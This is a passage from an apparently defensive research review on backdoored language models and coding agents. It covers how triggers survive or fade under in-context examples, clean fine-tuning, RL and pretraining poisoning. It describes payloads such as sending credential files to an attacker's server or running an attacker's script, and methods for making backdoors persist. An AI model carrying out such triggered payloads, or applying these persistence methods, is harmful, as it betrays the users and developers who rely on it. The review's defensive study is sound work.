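The wordings that gave the highest clean accuracy also tended to give the highest ASR. A company that tests several prompts and keeps the most accurate one will therefore probably end up with a high ASR too.

Every prompt in these tests contained four examples of the task, but many of the backdoors still worked. The largest model had an ASR of 100% on film reviews and on Trec, 81% on a task that sorts encyclopedia entries and 59% on news topics. The smallest model's figures, in the same order, were 48%, 59%, 2% and 62%. Kandpal and colleagues didn't run the same prompts without examples, so the examples may have lowered these rates somewhat.

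Kandpal and colleagues then added the trigger to the examples and kept the correct labels. For the cinema chain, such an example would be a complaint that contains "marzipan" and is labelled "negative". ASR fell on every model as more of the examples contained the trigger, though it fell less on the larger models. This is the closest any experiment on these defences comes to testing whether examples compete with a backdoor, and it suggests that they do when they directly contradict it.

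A formula by Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, helps to show why the trigger makes such a difference. They study a related attack, in which the attacker plants poisoned examples in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two rules, one that does the task and one that follows the backdoor. The odds in favour of the task rule are

odds = prior odds × c^n × d^m

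Here n is the number of clean examples and m is the number of poisoned ones. The factor c is the probability of a clean example's label under the task rule divided by its probability under the backdoor rule, and d is the same ratio for a poisoned example. Under some simplifying assumptions, the attack succeeds with probability at most 1 / (1 + odds).

Ren and colleagues don't apply this to poisoned weights, but one can. The prompt contains no poisoned examples, so m is zero. Poisoning the weights has already set the prior odds heavily against the task when the trigger is present, say 1 to 99 for an ASR of 99%. The backdoor rule gives correct labels whenever the trigger is absent, so it predicts the clean examples about as well as the task rule does. c is therefore close to 1, and multiplying by it ten or thirty times leaves the odds close to 1 to 99.

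A complaint with "marzipan" and the label "negative" is different, because the backdoor rule makes that label very improbable. If each such example is 50 times as probable under the task rule as under the backdoor rule, two of them raise the odds of the task rule from 1/99 to about 25, and the limit on ASR drops to 4%. These numbers are invented, but the argument agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' findings. It is incomplete, though, since ordinary clean examples did lower ASR for Mo and co-workers, in one case almost to zero. Either c is somewhat above 1 in practice or the change of format accounts for part of the drop. With c at 1.5, ten clean examples would lower the limit from 99% to 63%.

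A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write such examples on purpose. Kandpal and colleagues say they found no successful defence that relied on prompts alone. On the same kind of backdoor, 500 steps of further training on ordinary books cut the attack success rate of a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 97% to 6%, the same as before poisoning.

### Why LLaMA2 and Flan-T5 differed

None of the likely reasons fully explains the uneven results in the experiment by Qiang and colleagues. They used only two randomly drawn examples, so about half of the pairs for film reviews would have had the same label twice. Mo and colleagues used up to ten examples and always balanced the labels. But with ten random examples, LLaMA2-7b still had an ASR of 55% to 60% for the sentence and grammar triggers, about as bad as the 58% of negative reviews it got wrong with two examples in Qiang and colleagues'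 experiment. Only the rare-word trigger was much easier to suppress. The kind of trigger therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of examples.

Attack strength explains the results less well. Mo and co-workers poisoned a far larger share of the data and often got better repairs. Of the four models Qiang and colleagues tested, LLaMA2-13b had the strongest backdoor and recovered best.

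The type of model can't be the only cause either, because Flan-T5-large responded well to two examples when the trigger was in the instruction. It is smaller than the two Flan-T5 models that failed, and Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models follow their training more and their prompts less. Within the LLaMA2 family, though, only the larger model recovered.

The remaining explanation, the trigger's position, looks like the best one for Flan-T5. Qiang and colleagues put the trigger at the end of the review, close to where the answer begins, and clean examples have nothing there that contrasts with it. When the trigger is in the instruction, each clean example contains a correct instruction that contrasts directly with it. A test of this would vary the trigger's position while using the same Flan-T5 model and the same set of examples.

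### When the examples are poisoned

Drawing thirty examples from a contaminated pool is much riskier than drawing two. If 10% of the pool were poisoned, a random draw of thirty would be entirely clean only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). A poisoned example would also do active harm, because it shows the model the trigger next to the payload.

An attacker can use in-context examples to create a backdoor even in a model whose weights are clean. Ren and colleagues study this attack, which matters for any product that takes its examples from shared templates or from sources its owner doesn't control. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that corrupts the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation. If a company keeps its defensive examples there, one successful intrusion would affect all its users.

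The defence proposed by Ren and colleagues also adds clean examples. They pick half for their similarity to the examples already in the prompt, which may resemble the trigger, and half because the model labels them correctly with high confidence. On film reviews, this cut ASR from 99.45% to 38.39% on GPT-NeoX-20B and from 47.63% to 17.16% on Llama3 8B. It was much less effective on OPT-66B, where ASR fell from 100% to 76.35% and clean accuracy dropped from 87.64% to 68.59%. On school mathematics, Llama3 8B still wrote out the attacker's extra reasoning step 64.29% of the time, down from 98.33%.

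Ren and colleagues write that the method of Mo and co-workers does not work well against poisoned prompts, but they mainly compare their own method with ONION and back-translation. In a smaller test on GPT-Neo-1.3B, they did add randomly chosen clean examples, the simplest version of Mo and co-workers' method. These also helped, though less than the selected examples.

### Models that write out their reasoning

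Newer models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a backdoor can corrupt that reasoning. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) fine-tuned models to add a false step when a trigger appears, such as multiplying the correct result by 2.1. They used Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, two open-weight models from 2025, and the older LLaMA2-13b.

Truong and Le considered a repair that uses only the prompt. It combines a warning about backdoors with worked examples of how to spot a trigger and ignore it, whereas Mo and co-workers supply only plain correct answers. Truong and Le conclude that the repair doesn't work against backdoors in the weights. Their evidence is one answer from Qwen3, which correctly counted nine toys and then multiplied by 2.1 to get 18.9. They give no success rate, and a repair that works most of the time could still fail once. They also show a false alarm,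 in which a model treated the words "For Christmas" in an ordinary question as a trigger.

As a defence, Truong and Le recommend training on similar examples. They insert about 50 made-up triggers into questions, have a clean model write answers that point out the trigger and ignore it, and train the backdoored model on these answers together with ordinary ones. A second round of training teaches the model to prefer such answers to backdoored ones, and to prefer plain answers when no trigger is present. They test the trained model with triggers that weren't among the 50.

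On school mathematics, accuracy on triggered questions rose from 4.9% to 91.7% for Qwen3 and from 3.6% to 72.4% for GPT-OSS. These gains closed about 94% and 76% of the gap to the original models' accuracy on clean questions. Truong and Le attribute the shortfall on GPT-OSS to general damage the attack did to the model's reasoning. Even without the trigger, the backdoored model scored 74.4%, against 93.9% for the original.

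Llama3 8B appears to be the newest model with a published ASR for plain defensive examples against poisoned weights. There seems to be no such test on any leading model of 2025 or 2026. Current models follow examples in a prompt much better than LLaMA2 did, which might make the repair stronger. But Kandpal and colleagues found that the repair got weaker as models got larger, and film review examples left an ASR of 57% on Llama3 8B with the rare-word trigger, against 17% on LLaMA2-7b. This comparison is loose because Mo and co-workers don't state how many examples they gave Llama3.

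## Clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after a backdoor is installed

Clean fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike worked examples in the prompt. In an experiment by Qiang and colleagues, it restored most of the lost accuracy, even though clean examples don't normally contain the trigger.

### Why clean examples can weaken a backdoor

A model uses largely the same weights to read a complaint with or without the trigger word "marzipan". Suppose the model labels a clean complaint "negative" with a probability of only 80%. Training on that complaint shifts the weights to raise the probability. The shift also makes the payload, "positive", slightly less likely for complaints that contain "marzipan", because the rest of their text is similar. Training on a clean favourable review can have the opposite effect, because it makes the label "positive" more likely in general.

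A formula makes this more exact. The backdoor loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the payload on a triggered input, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A step of clean fine-tuning subtracts η times the clean gradient from the weights, where η is the learning rate. For a small step,

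change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot product in brackets multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A negative dot product raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. A dot product of zero leaves the backdoor unchanged, and a positive one strengthens it. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used this formula in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* to explain why fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor in BERT, an early language model from Google.

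Suppose the backdoor loss starts at 0.1, so that the payload has a probability of e^−0.1, or about 90%. With η = 0.01 and a dot product of −2, each step adds 0.02 to the loss. After 100 steps the loss is 2.1 and the probability is about 12%. With other dot products, the same 100 steps give very different results:

| Dot product at every step | Backdoor loss after 100 steps | Probability of the payload |
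|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.1 | 12% |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| +0.05 | 0.05 | 95% |

This is an idealisation, because the dot product changes during real training. The clean gradient shrinks as the model learns the clean examples, so erosion tends to slow. The backdoor gradient is tiny while the model is almost certain to produce the payload and grows as the payload becomes less likely, so a strong backdoor may hardly change at first and then weaken quickly.

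The formula also leaves out terms in η², which matter when the steps are large. If the attacker has fully minimized the backdoor's loss, the backdoor gradient is zero and the formula predicts no change. But moving the weights far enough in almost any direction will still raise the loss, so a high learning rate can damage a backdoor more than the formula predicts.

Fine-tuning on clean data has trouble changing some parts of a backdoor. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Kurita and colleagues point out that fine-tuning hardly changes these numbers for words that are rare in the data. If the trigger were "marzipan", its numbers would stay almost as the attacker left them. A common word makes a worse trigger because it appears in the clean data with correct labels, so training overwrites its link to the attacker's chosen output.

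### Coding agents through SFT and then RL

Companies often build a product by training someone else's open-weight model further. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5 with more pretraining, a short stage of SFT and a lot of RL. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues give this example in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) and ask whether such training would remove a backdoor already in the starting model.

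The researchers used three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, as agents that read files and run commands to solve software problems. The trigger was a short comment in the code the agent reads, and the payload was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker's server. To install the backdoor, the researchers trained each model on 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair had one example with the trigger and the payload, and one that showed the same situation without the trigger, followed by a normal action.

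They then trained the models as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They first ran 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 records of agents solving other software problems. Each update used eight records, so the model went through the whole set nearly five times. After SFT, they ran 150 steps of RL on a further set of problems. The model made four attempts at each problem. Each attempt earned a full score if it solved the problem, a partial score if its change to the code resembled the correct one, and nothing if it made no change.

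The table gives the ASR in percent. In the main test, the trigger appears at a random point in the agent's work. In the second test, it appears at the earliest possible point, when the agent has done little or nothing.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL | After SFT, early trigger | After RL, early trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
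| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and RL left the rest roughly unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 situations, so the changes during RL in the main test amount to one situation at most. The rise from 6% to 12% on the 30B model is a difference of six situations, which could be chance.

The researchers generated one answer per situation, always taking the most probable next word. If the payload had a 30% chance and the normal action 70%, the result would count as a failed attack, but an agent that picks its words partly at random would send the credentials in about 30% of runs. The residual backdoor may therefore be more useful to an attacker with many tries than an ASR of 7% or 8% suggests.

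RL may have had so little effect because it barely moved the weights. Its learning rate was a hundred times lower than SFT's, and it ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. The researchers also used RL problems without the trigger, so the model never got a low score for producing the payload. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer training would remove what remained of the backdoor.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, report a similar result for agents that browse websites or handle customers' requests. RL that rewarded success at the task made their agents better at it but didn't remove the backdoor. This fits the formula too, since getting better at a task doesn't require any change in what the model does when the trigger appears.

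### Did the agents still work?

Zhan and colleagues also gave each model 300 software problems without the trigger. The percentages solved show that the 30B model was in poor shape before any repair began:

| Model | Before the backdoor | With the backdoor | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 7B | 0 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 30B | 33.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Installing the backdoor removed four fifths of the 30B model's ability. A developer who ran any standard test would have noticed the loss and probably wouldn't have built a product on the model. So its low ASR after SFT is weak evidence that SFT would work on a capable model with a well-hidden backdoor.

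Clean training didn't bring the lost ability back either, and the model solved slightly fewer problems after the training than when it was released. The damage from the backdoor may have been hard to undo, or the clean training may have been bad for this kind of model. Running the same SFT and RL on an unpoisoned 30B model would distinguish between these explanations.

The smaller models solved nothing at first, so they had no ability to lose. They improved with each kind of training, except that the 3B model stayed at 6.7% during RL.

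None of this gives a recovery share, because in the situations with the trigger the researchers checked only whether the agent produced the payload.

### Testing the formula on real models

The real backdoors were much stronger than the one in the worked example. Before the clean SFT, the average loss on all three models was so low that the payload had a probability above 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues found a negative relation between the clean gradient and the backdoor gradient at that point on all three models, so the formula correctly predicted that clean training would erode the backdoor.

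Of the three models, the 7B model had the strongest backdoor, the least opposition between the two gradients, and the highest ASR after SFT, at 20%. Three models are too few to show whether backdoor strength or gradient opposition mattered more, so the researchers made more versions of one backdoored model, varying the backdoor's strength while keeping the relation between the gradients roughly constant. After the same clean SFT, ASR was 23% in the versions with the weakest backdoors and up to 95% in those with the strongest. ASR also tended to rise as the gradients became less opposed, though less regularly.

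This is good evidence that both properties matter, but a developer couldn't test for them, because measuring either one requires triggered inputs and the payload, which the developer doesn't have. The measurements also cover only the first step of training, and the repair took 3,000 steps.

In an earlier version of the main experiment, the researchers used nearly the same recipe but divided the data less strictly, so the same software problem could appear in more than one set. The installation data and the clean data had only two complete records in common, although they may have shared more of the underlying problems. After SFT, the plain backdoor had an ASR of 40% on the 7B model and 49% on the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The reason for such a large difference is unclear, and a developer shouldn't expect the main experiment's figures to hold for another model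 or dataset.

RL also had a larger effect in that version. On the 7B model with an early trigger, ASR rose from 51% to 70%, too large an increase to be explained by the choice of 100 test situations. Zhan and colleagues don't know the cause. The agent might have become better at writing commands, since the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the command named the right file and address. In that case, RL could raise ASR without strengthening the link between trigger and payload.

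### Repeating old data and adding new data

Zhan and colleagues found that training the 7B model for longer after the main SFT stage lowered ASR only slightly. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records doubled the length of the repair and reduced ASR from 20% to 17%. They then trained a checkpoint from near the end of that run for 800 more updates on the same records, which left ASR at 16%.

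They trained a second copy on 4,871 records that the model hadn't seen before. After 3,100 updates, ASR was down to 2%.

The formula suggests why. By this stage, the model had gone through the original records nearly ten times and presumably reproduced them well, so the clean gradient was too small to change the backdoor much. The model still made errors on new records that training could correct. An owner with a fixed computing budget might therefore do better to add examples than to make more passes over the same ones.

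The experiment gives a reason to try fresh data, but it doesn't show that fresh data alone made the difference. The new records were of failed attempts at software problems, while the original ones were of successful attempts, and the run on new records was almost four times as long. Training an agent on failures might also make it worse at its job, and Zhan and colleagues don't establish that it kept its ability.

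### Backdoors designed to survive

An attacker who expects the owner to train the model further can make the backdoor more resistant to that training. With one such method, Zhan and colleagues raised the attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74% on the 7B model, from 8% to 21% on the 3B model and from 7% to 37% on the 30B model. Reinforcement learning changed these figures by no more than two percentage points. The attacker in this test knew what kind of work the agent would do but had no access to the owner's training data.

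After SFT and RL, the models with a prepared backdoor solved at least as many ordinary software problems as those with a plain backdoor. A developer couldn't tell the two kinds of model apart by testing how well the agent works.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found an even larger difference on smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their payload was a refusal to answer, and the task was once again labelling film reviews. They first trained the backdoored models on clean film reviews. On the three models, a plain backdoor kept 70%, 5% and 0% of its original ASR, while a prepared one kept all of it. (The plain backdoor that disappeared completely was weak from the start, with an ASR of 46%.)

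The researchers then trained the models on programming and mathematics, mixing in some clean film reviews so that the models wouldn't forget how to label them. The prepared backdoor kept 99% to 100% of its ASR. Leaving out the film reviews lowered the 1.5B model's ASR from 100% to 67%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 88% to 81%.

So the training that preserved the skill also preserved the backdoor. An owner who doesn't need the skill could let the model forget it and also weaken the backdoor. The cinema chain can't do this, because it needs the model to label film reviews.

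For a plain backdoor, Cui and colleagues found that the clean and backdoor gradients were slightly aligned, with a similarity of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet ASR fell from 100% to 70%. Despite the apparent contradiction, the sign of their figure doesn't apply to the formula, because the formula is about changes in the weights and they took the gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of the text.

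The prepared backdoor also made the 1.5B model worse at mathematics. After all the training, that model solved 41% of the problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor. The other two models showed no such loss.

Attackers have turned to this kind of preparation partly because plain backdoors were easy to remove. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier attacks on models' safety behaviour that ordinary safety training could undo, and later work to make them last. Backdoors can also persist when no attacker has planned for it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that conditional behaviour researchers had deliberately trained into a model could survive several kinds of safety training.

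In other attacks, the user's own fine-tuning causes the backdoor to appear. Kurita and colleagues studied general-purpose weights that a user downloads and turns into a classifier, where the backdoor appears in the finished classifier. *You Are the Trigger* mentions fine-tuning as the trigger itself. An owner who tests the model only before fine-tuning it would miss such a backdoor, so the owner has to test it afterwards as well.

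### Why some experiments remove the backdoor and others don't

Kurita and colleagues' results, known as evidence that backdoors survive fine-tuning, depend heavily on the learning rate. The researchers installed four versions of a plain backdoor in BERT, each with a different set of training reviews, and then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews. At a learning rate of 0.00002, three of the four still had an ASR of 100%, and the other had 14.5%. At 0.00005 and with smaller batches, all four had ASRs between 10% and 40%. An unpoisoned model made the same mistake on 6% of the reviews.

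The researchers changed the learning rate and batch size separately on a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 65%, while using smaller batches made almost no difference. They suggest that fine-tuning at close to the highest learning rate the model can tolerate might be an effective defence.

Together, the higher learning rate and smaller batches reduced clean accuracy on film reviews by two points for the unpoisoned model and by two to nine points for the four poisoned ones. In a test on spam detection, training broke down at rates above 0.00002. The defence also failed against one of the prepared backdoors when the task was detecting offensive posts, where ASR stayed at 100% despite the higher rate.

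*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) studied image classifiers rather than language models and, despite its title, reports that ordinary fine-tuning failed in one of three situations. Fine-tuning worked well when the user adapted a backdoored model to a new task. In one case, ASR fell from 94.5% to 22.1% after 100 passes over the data. But when the researchers trained a classifier further on a clean version of its original data, the ASR of one backdoor was still 97.8% after 100 passes. The cinema chain's situation is closer to this second one, because the chain wants to repair the model for the task it already does.

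The result again depended on the learning rate. ASR stayed high at a low rate, while a rate a thousand times higher removed the backdoor within one pass but reduced clean accuracy. Sha and colleagues therefore alternated between high rates to remove the backdoor and low rates to restore accuracy. This lowered the ASR of the hard-to-remove backdoor to about 8%, with a clean accuracy of about 94%.

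Even this repair left the model easier to poison again. Reinstalling the same backdoor in one of the repaired classifiers took two passes over poisoned data to reach an attack success rate of 93.5%, while a classifier that had never had the backdoor needed seven for a similar rate.

Other research on images also finds that ordinary fine-tuning often changes the weights too little. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that fine-tuning failed to raise the backdoor loss for most of the attacks tested, even with all the available clean data, and that pushing the weights further from their starting values helped. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, also describes tests in which ordinary fine-tuning was largely ineffective and the size of the weights hardly changed. The particular learning rates don't transfer to language models,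 which developers train with different algorithms and much smaller steps, but Kurita and colleagues found the same general pattern with BERT.

The amount of clean data also matters, though a higher learning rate can partly make up for a shortage. Sha and colleagues' method cut the ASR of one backdoor to 4.4% with 20% of the original training images, but left it at 95.4% with 10%. On another image dataset, also with 10% of the images, tripling the highest learning rate cut ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%. An owner with few clean examples could also try raising the learning rate, but would have to watch clean accuracy closely, because a small dataset gives the model less chance to relearn what the larger updates destroy.

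It is less clear how similar the clean data should be to the inputs that carry the trigger. Similarity alone doesn't decide the outcome, although one would expect training on ordinary complaints to weaken a backdoor triggered by "marzipan" in complaints more than training on cookery books would. Kandpal and colleagues removed a backdoor for classification tasks with 500 steps of training on ordinary books. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, film reviews weakened the plain backdoor on all three models but helped to preserve the prepared one. According to the formula, the outcome depends on whether the clean gradient opposes the backdoor gradient, and similar data could push either way.

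As with examples in a prompt, correctly labelled reviews that contain the trigger should work best, and a large, varied dataset is more likely to include a few by accident. This is another reason to prefer new examples to more passes over the old ones.

The strength of the original backdoor explains some of the remaining disagreement. Boisvert and colleagues report that backdoors in a starting model remained effective after training on clean examples, but they had installed those backdoors with data that was 25% or 50% poisoned. Qiang and colleagues used data that was only 1.5% poisoned, and clean fine-tuning largely removed the backdoor on film reviews. One of Boisvert and colleagues' two tests also has only 25 tasks, so a single task changes the result of each trial by four percentage points. Poisoning during pretraining is a different case because the model goes through far more clean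 training before anyone uses it.

For coding agents, the learning rate is the most promising thing left to try. Zhan and colleagues used the same rate, 0.00005, for installing the backdoor, for the clean SFT and for the extra runs. A higher rate might have removed some of the 7% to 20% that survived, or the agents might have lost the little ability they had.

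## Backdoors planted during pretraining

Most of the backdoors described so far were planted during fine-tuning, shortly before the repair began. A backdoor planted during pretraining is followed by much more clean training. The model trains on the rest of the pretraining text, and then its developer turns it into an assistant or an agent, using post-training data that outsiders usually can't tamper with. This further training might repair the model before anyone discovers the backdoor.

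But the later data may be unrelated to the backdoor. Suppose an attacker publishes web pages claiming that a film review containing "marzipan" should always be labelled "positive". The honest reviews that the cinema chain later uses for fine-tuning don't contradict this claim, so they can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect.

### Clean text between the poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested how well backdoors work when almost all the pretraining text is clean. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computation efficiently. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish, which the researchers detected by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to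 a language model.

An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the rise was more than 200 at the end of pretraining for models of every size.

The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, with an average of about a billion tokens of clean text between consecutive poisoned documents, compared with about 48 million for the smallest model. The attack worked about equally well on both. If clean text quickly erased what the model learned from each poisoned document, the backdoor should have been far weaker in the largest model.

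Clean training before the poison gave no protection either. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues took copies of another model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. Training on four batches of only poisoned data gave each copy a strong backdoor.

### Continuing with clean text only

When poisoned data is scattered throughout pretraining, it keeps reinforcing the backdoor until pretraining ends. To see what happens when the poisoning stops earlier, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023 with published copies from many points in its training. They started from the copy saved after 71,000 of 143,000 steps and planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

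The three mixtures of clean and poisoned text differed in how much of each poisoned batch was poison and how often poisoned batches appeared. Once the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, training continued on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. ASR fell slowly with all three mixtures, but at different rates, even though the backdoors started out equally effective.

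One backdoor weakened faster than another at first, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues therefore remark that persistence doesn't seem to be "a 1-dimensional property". If a single number described how persistent a backdoor is, then of two backdoors that started equally strong, the more persistent one would remain stronger throughout.

In a hypothetical case, one backdoor drops to 60% within 500 steps and levels off at 50%, while another is still at 80% after 500 steps but falls to 30% after 3,000. An owner who compared them after 500 steps would worry more about the second, even though the first lasts longer. Souly and colleagues don't say what makes a backdoor last, because three mixtures are too few to tell.

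In another test, the researchers planted the backdoor near the end of Pythia's pretraining with five fully poisoned batches, then trained for 995 clean steps. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size would take about ten times as many steps. For example, if ASR fell by 5 points between steps 10 and 100, it would fall by about 5 more by step 1,000 and another 5 by step 10,000.

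The low learning rate may be part of the reason. Pythia's developers lowered the rate steadily during pretraining, so these last steps used almost the lowest rate of the run. In fine-tuning experiments on other models, low rates left backdoors in place. Nobody repeated the Pythia test at a higher rate.

The same 995 steps of clean training made the backdoor harder to find. Right after the poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. Clean training soon stopped most of them from doing so, but the real trigger still worked. The model also scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so those scores didn't reveal the backdoor.

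The decline can be faster. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, at the start of fine-tuning. Training on 100,000 clean examples then brought ASR close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The payload, data and learning rate all differed from those in the Pythia tests, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining backdoors are harder to remove in general.

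Souly and colleagues state that they didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. They ran a small approximation of it on Pythia, using 250 updates on German questions answered in English, and ASR fell almost to zero. But this data trained the model directly against the payload, which was to write German. Real safety training might do the same for a payload such as giving dangerous advice, because developers train against that behaviour anyway. It would be much less likely to do so for a payload that looks like ordinary work, such as a command that installs software.

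### A backdoor that was never there to remove

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) had already put poisoned models through post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then applied clean SFT, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one.

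A trigger that made the model output gibberish still worked after both stages, on up to 100% of prompts. It persisted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining text was poisoned. A second trigger, which made the model repeat private text from its prompt, also persisted. On models with more than a billion parameters, this second trigger extracted more text than a handwritten attack did on unpoisoned models.

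A third trigger, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) concluded in the first version of their paper that safety training "overwrites the backdoor", but withdrew this explanation in the conference version. Even before safety training, the models had not reliably learned to give harmful answers in response to the trigger, so SFT and DPO had no working backdoor to remove.

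The trigger still affected the models, which often produced incoherent text when it appeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had too little training to hold a coherent conversation about a harmful request.

The correction shows that, without a measurement from before post-training, a low ASR afterward may mean either that clean training removed the backdoor or that the attack failed in the first place. Souly and colleagues still cite the third trigger as a backdoor that mostly doesn't persist, which fits the paper's first version better than its corrected one.

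ASR is difficult to measure before post-training, though, because Zhang and colleagues designed their attacks for conversations, which a base model can't yet hold. For most of the attacks, they could only describe a few examples of the base models' output, so their results show how well the attacks worked after post-training, but not how much post-training had weakened them.

### Clean training can bring a backdoor out

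Hu and colleagues measured ASR before and after post-training and found that it rose. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of Qwen3, an open-weight model family from 2025. They poisoned at most 0.1% of the text. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

All the training data used after pretraining was clean. SFT made five passes through about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work and programming. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers to teach the model safe behaviour. RL used 200 command-line tasks with automatically checked results.

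Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. The ordinary string was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company; such a path could appear in a user's own request. The rare string was a row of unusual punctuation marks, which they placed in a message or log excerpt attached to an unrelated task. The table gives the ASR in percent within 32 tries, with the single-try rate in brackets. Figures are averages of three separately trained models.

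| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 8.0 (0.3) | 14.2 (0.7) | 15.4 (0.8) | 13.1 (0.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 2.9 (0.1) | 55.9 (14.1) | 56.0 (13.6) | 51.9 (10.9) |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 30.2 (3.8) | 92.0 (48.7) | 91.3 (48.3) | 92.7 (50.9) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4 (0.0) | 3.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.3) | 2.1 (0.1) |
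| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1 (0.0) | 6.8 (0.8) | 6.9 (0.8) | 4.0 (0.4) |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4 (0.0) | 13.1 (2.2) | 13.8 (2.3) | 10.5 (1.8) |

The finished 4B agent produced the attacker's command on about half of single tries with the ordinary string, but on only 1.8% with the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 tries would succeed about 44% of the time, but the actual figure was 10.5%. The backdoor must therefore work fairly often on a small group of prompts and almost never on the rest. An owner who tested the trigger on only a few prompts could easily miss that group.

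The biggest change came during SFT, which used no poisoned data. SFT can't have created the backdoor, because the unpoisoned models went through the same SFT and never produced the payload. Hu and colleagues explain that the association was already in the base model, but the model had not yet learned the chat format needed for it to take effect.

A chat model receives its input in a fixed layout, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer should begin. A base model hasn't learned to treat text in that layout as a request, so it may ramble or continue the user's message instead of replying with a command. What the model read during pretraining about a certain kind of file path can affect which command it gives only after SFT has taught it to answer.

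Something similar could happen to the cinema chain. If it gives the base model a complaint containing "marzipan", the model might continue the complaint, and the chain would record no attack. Fine-tuning on honest reviews trains the model to answer a review with a label, and the planted claim about "marzipan" can then make it give the wrong one.

However, a base model can sometimes act on the backdoor without SFT. After pretraining, one of the three 4B models had an ASR of 85.0% within 32 tries, while the other two were below 5%. SFT still made the payload more frequent in this model. All three 4B models produced it on at most 11.2% of single tries before SFT and at least 30.7% afterwards.

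SFT may also have supplied more than the chat format. Nearly half the examples were about command-line work and programming, so the models became better at writing commands while learning the format. Fine-tuning a poisoned base model on general conversation only could separate the two effects, as could asking it to continue ordinary documents that mention such a path, but Hu and colleagues report neither test.

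The same SFT recipe can expose one backdoor and suppress another. Among the three 0.6B models with the ordinary string, ASR ranged from 3.0% to 11.7% after pretraining, but in one of them it fell to 0.2% after SFT. Clean training must have weakened that model's backdoor or kept it from affecting the output.

A low ASR in a base model is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe to build on. A company that downloads such a model should test it again after its own SFT. If a backdoor then appears, the company should be careful about blaming its SFT data, because the data may be clean.

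### What DPO and RL did

DPO hardly changed the attack success rate, which is unsurprising because it made only about 220 updates, at a learning rate 40 times lower than in SFT, and its examples were about safe answers rather than commands.

RL had a somewhat larger effect on the rare string, lowering ASR within 32 tries by between a quarter and almost a half, depending on model size. It made little difference to the ordinary string. This may be because the rare-string test attached the trigger to everyday command-line tasks, like those used in RL, while the ordinary string appeared in requests to set up software. Results varied too much between models trained in the same way to be sure of this. For example, ASR for the rare string on the 4B model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% after RL.

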